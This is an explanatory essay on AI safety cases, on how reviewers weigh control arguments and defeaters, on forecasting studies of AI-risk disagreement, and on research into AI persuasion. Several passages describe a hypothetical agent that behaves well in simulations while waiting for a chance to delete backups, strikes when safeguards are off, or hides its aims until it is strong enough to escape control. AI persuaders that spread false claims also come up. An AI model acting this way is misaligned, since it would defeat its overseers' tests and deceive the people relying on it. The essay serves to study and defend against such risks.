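A safety case needs a scope and an objective. For the backups, the scope is one version of the agent, working on one company's servers for one year. The objective is to keep the probability of an unapproved deletion below one in a thousand. The developer divides the objective into smaller claims, gives a reason why they are enough to establish it, and supports each of them with evidence. The result is a tree with the objective at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A small tree might have these four branches:

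| Claim | Highest risk allowed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The backup system won't carry out a deletion command without a valid code | 0.01% | A machine-checked proof, and a check that the servers run the program it describes |
| The agent won't guess a code | 0.002% | Eight-digit codes and a limit of three attempts a day |
| The agent won't trick an employee into releasing a code | 0.05% | Exercises in which testers try to fool the staff |
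| The agent can't reach the disks except through the backup system | 0.03% | A search of the network by hired attackers |

These claims are enough partly because the four limits add up to 0.092%. But the agent might have a fifth way to destroy a backup, such as filling the disk. The developer therefore also has to claim that there is no fifth way and give evidence for it, for instance a record of how engineers looked for one.

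### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds. They expected developers to rely on them in this order as systems became more powerful:

- *Inability*: the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- *Control*: the system couldn't cause the harm, given the measures that restrain it.
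- *Trustworthiness*: the system could cause the harm but reliably won't.
- *Deference*: AI advisers who are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

An inability argument can't work for the company's agent, because any agent that can run a server can type a deletion command. The tree above is a control argument. Ten thousand clean simulations would support a trustworthiness argument, but the developer would also have to show that the agent isn't just behaving well until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. To argue from deference, the developer would first have to justify trusting the advisers.

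In 2024, the natural first argument for a model's safety was that it lacked the ability to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues observed that the four AI companies that had published safety frameworks by then focused on whether a model had certain dangerous capabilities. More capable systems would need other arguments. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments and gave none of them full marks for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems.

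The acceptable level of risk was also unsettled. As illustrative limits, Clymer and colleagues gave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a system's deployment, and Buhl and colleagues gave a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Evidence that easily satisfied the first limit could fall far short of the second.

### What a clean test record supports

If a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses this result to explain why testing alone can't justify trust in critical systems. Suppose a company's AI agent will carry out a million tasks in a year. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, and the agent has completed ten thousand tasks without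 failing, the chance that it will complete the next million without failing is only about 1%.

Aviation has a much harder target. Some failures have to be so rare that nobody expects even one in the entire working life of an aircraft type, which may be a billion flights. Establishing that from tests alone would take about 115,000 years. Engineers can certify aircraft because they have other grounds for confidence. If they are 90% sure that the software has no faults, the probability that it never fails is at least 90%, however many flights there are. According to Rushby's *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020), the safety case has to justify that 90% confidence that there are no faults. To meet its objective, the company would have to be 99.9% sure that its safeguards had no relevant fault, unless it also had evidence that a faulty safeguard would seldom matter.

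Developers can also misread what their evidence measures. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put more armour on its planes. Returning planes had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the engines needed the armour rather than the fuselage, because the figures covered only planes that had returned, and planes with badly damaged engines had not. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want a safety case to state separately what the evidence measured and what the developer infers from it.

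The agent's test record comes from simulations, but it is used to infer how the agent will behave on live servers. An agent that recognised the simulations and was waiting for a better opportunity would pass them just as a safe agent would. Passing is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so even ten thousand more tests of the same kind wouldn't help to tell them apart. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even to somebody who had seen the earlier evidence.

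### The indefeasibility standard

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires the justification in a safety case to be *indefeasible*. Rushby took this unusually strict standard from epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a clock that reads two and so believes that it is two o'clock. The belief is true, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Although the person has a reasonable justification, most people wouldn't call the belief knowledge. One diagnosis is that the justification has a defeater, because anyone who learned that the clock had stopped would no longer have a reason to trust it. An indefeasible justification has no defeaters.

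For a safety case, this means that no new information would make us stop believing it or, "more realistically", that we can't imagine any that would. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, require that no *credible* new information would change the assessment.

Assurance 2.0 also requires every reasoning step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be. Many other approaches accept smaller claims that only "strongly suggest" the larger one. Rushby objects that this leaves a gap that a defeater could fill. In the backup case, the four claims imply the objective only if the developer adds the claim that the agent has no fifth way to destroy a backup. That claim is uncertain, but once it is stated, anyone can ask for the evidence.

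Indefeasible cases and knockdown arguments are similar, but an argument can be one without being the other. The arguments for the ether may have been knockdown in the 1890s, but they were not literally indefeasible, because new information did change physicists' minds. They would still have passed the weaker, "more realistic" test if no physicist at the time could have imagined that information. This is a serious weakness in the test, because it makes the standard depend partly on the reviewers' imagination.

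Indefeasibility concerns a decision, and somebody has to choose how much evidence the decision needs. If nothing credible could move the estimated risk from 0.09% to above 0.1%, the company's decision is stable. But a reasonable outsider might want stronger evidence for the 0.09% estimate than the company did, and would not be strongly irrational by Ballantyne's definition.

### How reviewers handle defeaters

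Suppose a reviewer suspects that the agent can open the cloud provider's control panel, from which anyone can erase disks. The reviewer attaches this doubt, called a defeater, to the claim that the agent can reach the disks only through the backup system. That claim immediately counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the objective. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to frontier AI, and adds that any probabilities assigned to those claims are meaningless until someone resolves the defeater.

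The developer's team then investigates. If it can show that the agent's account has no access to the panel, it has *refuted* the defeater, and the claim regains its support. If the reviewer was right, the team has *sustained* the defeater and must change the argument, the system or both. Either way, the exchange stays on record in the case, so a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

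Reviewers can search for defeaters systematically. Rushby uses a classification that originated with the philosopher John Pollock. A *rebutting* defeater, such as a recording of the agent deleting a backup without a code, contradicts a claim. An *undercutting* defeater, such as the possibility of a full disk, challenges the inference. An *undermining* defeater, such as the discovery that the staff knew about the deception exercises in advance, casts doubt on the evidence. Reviewers can also start from the opposite claim, "the agent will delete a backup", and try to eliminate every way it could be true. This method, *eliminative argumentation*, goes back to Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal for establishing scientific theories, and engineers have used it for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

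Rushby wants developers to manage doubts that are matters of degree and eliminate doubts that would invalidate the evidence entirely. Tests never cover every task, for example, but more tests leave fewer gaps. If the agent that passed the tests isn't the version on the servers, however, the number of tests makes no difference.

Developers may leave a doubt unresolved if they can show that its likelihood, combined with its worst consequences, is too small to matter. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the resulting risks into four levels:

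| Level | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the acceptable risk | No |
| Minor | One is acceptable, but many together might not be | Only if the group is manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor risks that is acceptable in total | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind are acceptable in total | Yes |

For example, a program that checks code may leave some warnings for people to judge. Because people make mistakes, ten such warnings might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

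Putting a number on the whole case is harder. If a case rests on 100 independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, multiplying the probabilities gives only 37% confidence in the conclusion. Adding the doubts, which is safer when the claims may be connected, gives zero confidence. With both methods, deleting some of the evidence and changing nothing else raises the result, which is absurd. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these methods, but by 2025 they no longer did so for general use. Their new method takes account of why an argument has several parts. For instance, testing and automatic code analysis may both look for the same fault, and together they should *raise* confidence that it is absent. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in safety cases and got implausible results from every one by slightly changing the proposers'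 own examples.

### Heuristic arguments

Much of the difficulty is knowing how risks are connected. Suppose the company adds a second safeguard, a program that reviews every deletion, and each safeguard fails to stop an unapproved deletion 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. If the failures always have the same cause, such as a faulty software library that both use, both safeguards fail 1% of the time, and the second adds nothing.

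Even a slight connection between the safeguards' failures matters. Suppose a shared cause disables both safeguards 0.1% of the time, and their other failures are independent. Each still fails 1% of the time overall, but they fail together about 0.108% of the time, nearly eleven times the 0.01% estimate that assumes full independence. A single attempt in the year would then put the risk above one in a thousand.

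These figures also hold only if the attempt comes at a random moment. If safeguards fail because they are sometimes switched off, a 0.01% chance that both fail means that both are off for about 53 minutes a year. An agent that could tell when both were off could wait until then to act.

People usually treat events as independent until they learn of a connection. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study arguments that rely on this default, and call them *heuristic arguments*. Their main example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln *N*)², so there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs up to *N*. This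 number grows without limit as *N* increases, which is a good reason to expect infinitely many twin primes, although it is far from a proof.

The only primes that differ by one are 2 and 3, because one number in any such pair is even. Yet the same argument predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many such pairs. Its probabilities accounted for chance but not for the possibility that somebody had overlooked a connection between the two numbers, in this case that one of them must be even. For twin primes, accounting for all the known connections raises the estimate by only about 30%.

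A shared component can cause a similar mistake. Christiano and colleagues describe a small logic circuit whose output is 1 when exactly one of two gates is on. Each gate is on with probability 3/8, so under the presumption of independence the probability that the output is 1 is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. But the gates share an input, and the correct probability is 25%.

Christiano and colleagues would like a program, a *heuristic estimator*, that evaluates these arguments as a proof checker evaluates proofs. A proof checker needs only one valid proof to settle a question, but a heuristic estimator would use all the arguments offered so far to make its best estimate, and revise it when someone pointed out another connection. Its estimates should agree with any proofs it is given and shouldn't change when someone repeats an argument or adds an irrelevant one. In 2022 they knew of no estimator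 that met all their conditions.

Selective evidence could mislead even an ideal estimator. Suppose three unknown numbers are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. An arguer who knows that the first is +1 and the other two are −1 could choose to prove only the value of the first. The estimate would rise to 1, although the true sum is −1. A developer could do the same by reporting only the connections that make an agent look safer. A heuristic argument is therefore much more convincing if an opponent has also had the chance to contribute.

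These arguments could be most useful for rare failures. Suppose an analysis of the agent's workings shows that it deletes a backup only when 20 apparently unrelated conditions hold at once, each true half the time. The estimated probability is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million per task. Ten thousand random tests would have only about a 1% chance of revealing the behaviour. If somebody finds that two of the conditions almost always occur together, the estimate doubles.

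The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, hopes to extend it to large neural networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to follow the structure a network acquires during training, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the network until the estimate is acceptably low. The researchers try never to assume that behaviour they haven't seen resembles behaviour they have. They can already estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than by sampling, but they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI replaces human researchers. A safety case for a large model therefore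 can't yet rely on an estimate of catastrophic failure from this method, though people already assume independence in many ordinary risk calculations without saying so.

### Defeaters that nobody has thought of

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody can show that a list of defeaters is complete. A developer may answer every objection raised and still miss one that would undermine the safety case. Similarly, two safeguards may be connected in a way that engineers have not yet found.

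Rushby concedes that we can't be certain we have thought of everything, but replies that the developer can explicitly claim completeness and support the claim with evidence. For the backups, the evidence would cover how engineers searched for ways to destroy one, how carefully they searched, and how well the same method had worked elsewhere. Rushby thinks this is better than an argument that admits there may be further conditions but leaves them unnamed. By making the claim explicit, the developer tells reviewers that "this is where we make our stand", so they know which claim to challenge.

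This is a good reply where the search method has a track record. Rushby reported in 2020 that no catastrophic failure of a civil aircraft had been attributed to software certified to the strictest level. Even that record has limits, because as far as Rushby knew, the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong.

The reply is weaker for AI. Rushby acknowledges that current methods depend on engineers listing the possibilities, and that machine learning and unpredictable surroundings make this difficult. The company's engineers might manage to list every connection to its disks, but they are much less likely to list everything an agent could say to an employee.

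Counting resolved defeaters doesn't answer the objection. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that records 19 resolved defeaters out of 20 as 19|20. The notation doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and it leaves out defeaters that nobody raised. A developer could also improve the score by raising easy objections and answering them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes that developers record why they included or dismissed each defeater, what they assumed, and how much it could weaken the argument.

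Two separate teams can give a better indication, by a method that biologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose each team finds 20 defeaters, and 16 are on both lists. The second team found 80% of the first team's defeaters, so perhaps it found 80% of all there are, which would make 25. Together the teams have found 24, so about one is probably missing. But this calculation works only if the teams search independently and all defeaters are equally easy to find. Teams with the same training will tend to overlook the same things, and their large overlap will make the list look more complete than it is. The same caution applies to using language models to find defeaters, an approach that *CoDefeater* (2024) explores in two case studies, because several copies of one model don't search independently.

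### Whether reviewers would agree

Developers who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it, so Rushby recommends several reviewers with different points of view. Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that regulators put the AI system "on trial" by reviewing a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case.

Different reviewers may still reach different verdicts on the same case. They may also interpret the same words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers differed in how they interpreted the assessment that it had a "fair chance". Numbers remove that ambiguity but can create false confidence. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers relied on low numerical estimates of risk although engineers were seriously concerned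 about seals in cold weather.

Buhl and colleagues reported in 2024 that there was little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners considered them effective. Practitioners' approval doesn't show that independent reviewers would agree about a given safety case. Researchers could test this by planting serious flaws in a safety case and giving it to several teams that don't communicate. They would have to count the flaws each team found as well as compare the verdicts, because teams that all missed the same flaw could also agree.

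## Whether arguments about AI risk change informed minds

A safety case concerns one system in one setting. Researchers know more about how people respond to the much broader argument that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilisation. They have presented it to well-informed sceptics, some of whom studied it for weeks.

### Two months of organised disagreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting, ran a tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. Neither group changed the other's estimates much, although FRI rewarded persuasive arguments. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants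 had barely encountered the case for AI risk before and had too little time to absorb it while working on a dozen other questions.

FRI tested this suspicion in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists whom staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had recommended or approved.

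The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent in which they summarised each other's views. Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

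| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six credited events outside the project, such as the recent release of GPT-4 and politicians and the public starting to take AI risk more seriously. At the end, the median sceptic would still have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%. The agreement theorems don't rule out this disagreement, because the participants probably never shared a prior.

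The study may exaggerate how stubborn informed people are. FRI chose participants who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already taken part in one tournament without becoming worried. The study is good evidence that disagreement can survive long and serious discussion, but weaker evidence about how a typical informed person would respond. In the survey behind *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said there was no shift, and about 41% said it was complicated.

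### Why the disagreement lasted

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups disagreed. At the end, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and each group's list for the other side largely matched what that side had written. The concerned group knew, for instance, that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted theories without real examples. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that being able to summarise an argument may not be the deepest kind of understanding.

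The groups also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on 33. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

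That average can hide large changes of mind, because an event that would alarm the sceptics adds little to it if they think the event is improbable. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance also can't consistently think they are more than 10% likely to raise that figure above 1% later, because the average of their possible later forecasts has to equal their present one.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in most economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450,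 while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Many sceptics therefore accepted much of the argument but expected the change to come much later.

The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and was more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. No test due by 2030 could easily settle which starting point is better.

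Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. It also means that an argument can spread through a group without every member judging it, so a later consensus would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

Participants could also agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic thought the same policies were justified whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

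The forecasts are now more than three years old, and AI has advanced faster than either side of the original tournament expected. The superforecasters had predicted that an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had predicted 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that later occurred.

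These errors weaken the sceptics' claim that 2100 is too soon to worry about, but they don't show that the 20% forecast was right, because a system can be very capable without being inclined to harm anyone. In 2023, participants had said that progress in many AI capabilities would do little to change their forecasts of catastrophe. When the study was published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), its subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits".

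### Familiarity and concern

Even if two months of study barely moved the sceptics, unfamiliarity with the arguments might still explain why other experts aren't worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. Two thirds were academics and about 9% were AI safety researchers. Only about 10% of those emailed responded, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

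Field asked respondents how well they knew certain concepts from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew it better tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (a correlation of −0.23). Among those less familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 41% agreed that we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept well.

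Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation fits that explanation, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation is also weak, at −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

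The safety researchers may have produced much of the correlation between knowing safety terms and worrying about AI risk. They knew the terms better than the other respondents did, and their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. Including such a group in the sample would create a correlation even if learning about instrumental convergence had never changed anybody's mind. Familiarity with a term is also a poor measure of whether someone understands an argument. About half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", which names the theory behind that prediction.

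A sceptic could equally blame the most concerned respondents' worry on ignorance of how AI systems work, since those respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. Neither inference is justified without evidence about whether learning something new changes people's views.

Field's survey included a small experiment of that kind. Respondents each read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology or AI, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news story about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of a complicated argument, although the FRI sceptics weren't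 persuaded after 80 hours.

### A nearly complete argument and its critics

In 2024 Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen tried to set out a mostly complete argument for catastrophe in one report. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People will use AI for scientific projects as large as the Manhattan Project.
2. An AI system that can do such work must pursue outcomes and overcome unexpected obstacles.
3. It must also learn as it goes, so its abilities will change after training.
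4. Developers train AI systems on their behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The system will therefore probably have goals that nobody intended.
5. People can't supervise such a system closely enough to keep it safe and still get much faster research from it.
6. The system could therefore escape control and disempower humanity.

Barnett and Gillen invited readers who rejected a step to consider what would follow if the earlier steps were true. This helps locate disagreement, but it also shows how doubts accumulate. Someone who accepts the first step and gives each of the other five an 80% chance of being right, assuming those before it, should give the conclusion only about a 33% chance based on this argument.

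Some readers praised the report as one of the best explanations of the problem. One of its authors later wrote that it hadn't been a total failure, but that it didn't seem to have made the beliefs it argued for much more common. One reader who had only skimmed it complained that it didn't address any of the questions on which their view depended. Another suggested that a system could perhaps make scientific discoveries without having goals about the outside world, just as a chess program plays to win without having any goal about whether someone switches it off afterwards.

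The report listed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of ambitious science. A later comment said that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, apparently without attempting a takeover. This is consistent with Barnett and Gillen's argument, because a system with bad goals might cooperate until it had enough power to stop.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects to reasoning of this kind. (The first author is Matthew Barnett of the AI company Mechanize, not Peter Barnett.) The paper criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but the book shares several premises with the 2024 report.

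One disputed premise is Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced humans who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network and so controls the result much more precisely. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it doesn't answer the claim that different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, because precise control helps only if developers can tell which version of the network has the goals they want.

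They also disagree about whether people will get a chance to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods tested on weak systems will have to work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages, and compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. Gradual progress would help if dangerous systems made visible mistakes along the way, but less so if they hid their aims until they were stronger, as predicted in the 2024 report.

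The deepest dispute is about evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI system's friendliness proves little, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to work of planning to poison everyone. We dismiss that suspicion because we know a lot about people, and very few of them are poisoners. We have no comparable record for highly capable AI systems, so the analogy is partly circular. But Barnett and colleagues are right to ask what observation would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. If no behaviour by present systems could lower its probability, none could raise it either, and its supporters couldn't cite cases of AI systems cheating or blackmailing people as evidence for it.

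### Persuasion without truth

The FRI participants and the critics of these arguments were hard to persuade, but people who are easier to persuade aren't necessarily better at finding the truth. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Compared with that group, the average shifts in favour of the policy were:

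| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited lay people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Lay people who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The AI systems' advantage came largely from speed. They answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI.

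At full speed, the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of false claims participants heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by saying that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, which few people can do when a new claim arrives every 23 seconds.

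Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran an even clearer test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, having the same systems argue for opposite conclusions with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. AI systems allowed to lie substantially raised belief when they argued for the theory and substantially lowered it when they argued against it. The truth still had some advantages, since arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading arguments. Telling a model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

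In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI systems reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as well when they supplied facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade as when they tried to persuade. Of the changes tested, only telling the systems to avoid evidence and reasoned argument made a clear difference. People seem to respond to what looks like evidence, which is reasonable, but they often can't tell whether it is true.

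Outside such experiments, the effects may be much smaller. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

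The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so its users may simply have heard fewer arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI systems' effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again five to ten months later. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

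A safety review is more like the open conversation, since reviewers come to hear the case. Their expertise may not protect them from being swayed. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions with two defensible options, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when explaining their choices. They weren't necessarily making mistakes, since both options were defensible. But their agreement wasn't independent support for the agent's choice, because the coin flip that determined its choice had also influenced theirs.

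### When it is reasonable to resist

Resisting an argument is sometimes sensible. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's instructions to persuade them were less persuaded on all 60 policy issues tested. An arguer with such instructions has a reason to leave out inconvenient facts, so listeners should give its case less weight.

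Scott Alexander defended a more general resistance to arguments in a 2013 essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He had found Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric version of ancient history convincing, then the rebuttals, then Velikovsky's replies. Other cranks were nearly as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that someone who can't tell good arguments from clever bad ones should often ignore both and keep their existing belief.

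By Bayes' rule, finding an argument convincing should raise a person's belief in its claim only if arguments for true claims convince that person more often than arguments for false ones. Suppose a board member finds 90% of expert arguments for true claims convincing, and also 90% of expert arguments for false ones. A convincing argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the board member's belief. If only 60% of the arguments for false claims were convincing, the ratio would be 1.5, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 60%, or one of 0.1% to 0.15%.

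Such a reader is usually not irrational under Ballantyne's definition, because it applies only to rejecting knockdown arguments, and most arguments about AI risk aren't knockdown. The harder case is a knockdown argument that sounds to the reader just like the clever bad ones. Whether the reader may reject it depends on whether they have good reason to doubt that they understand it.

If understanding an argument includes seeing whether its premises support its conclusion, the reader has reason to doubt that they understand it, because bad arguments have seemed just as clear before. Like Claire, who believed she had eaten peyote, the reader then isn't irrational. But if understanding means only knowing what the argument says, the reader may be sure they understand it and doubt only their ability to judge it. The definition would then count a sensible person as strongly irrational. The first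 meaning is therefore better, and it fits Claire's case, since she worried that she might not be thinking clearly. With that meaning, though, most people who hear even a knockdown argument may be able to reject it without being irrational.

People can be excused for not accepting a persuasive argument only if similar arguments have actually fooled them before. An engineer who has spent years finding faults in access controls can't use this excuse to dismiss a short argument about backup codes, but almost anyone can use it for forecasts about 2100, including people already convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe. The excuse can justify keeping a prior, but it can't show whether that prior should have been 0.1% or 25%.

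Someone who distrusts eloquence can still respond to evidence such as a successful prediction or a working demonstration, which false claims seldom produce. The FRI sceptics took roughly this position when they said that real examples of dangerous AI behaviour would change their minds. This policy is sensible if people will see such behaviour while they can still correct the systems, but Barnett and Gillen give reasons to doubt that they will.

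## Testing whether a reasoner has understood an argument

The forecasts alone from the Forecasting Research Institute's project couldn't show which participants had understood the other side. People may agree with an argument they don't understand because they trust a colleague, are tired of the discussion or want to launch on time. They may also understand an argument and reject it. An engineer can follow every step of the proof about the backups and still reject it because they know the system deletes its oldest files when the disk is full.

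Suppose that 80% of the engineers who understand an argument accept it, as do 60% of those who don't understand it. If an examiner is initially 50% confident that an engineer understands the argument, learning that the engineer accepts it should raise that confidence only to 57%. A better test would ask questions that people who understand the argument usually get right and others usually get wrong, whether or not they agree with the conclusion.

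### Why checking every step isn't enough

Many mathematicians think that understanding an argument takes more than confirming each of its steps. *Understanding in mathematics* (2024) quotes Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under that collective name. Bourbaki held that a reader who has verified each deduction in a proof doesn't really understand it until they also see which ideas led to this chain of deductions instead of another.

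Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 4² + 7². This is true of any two such numbers, because

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)².

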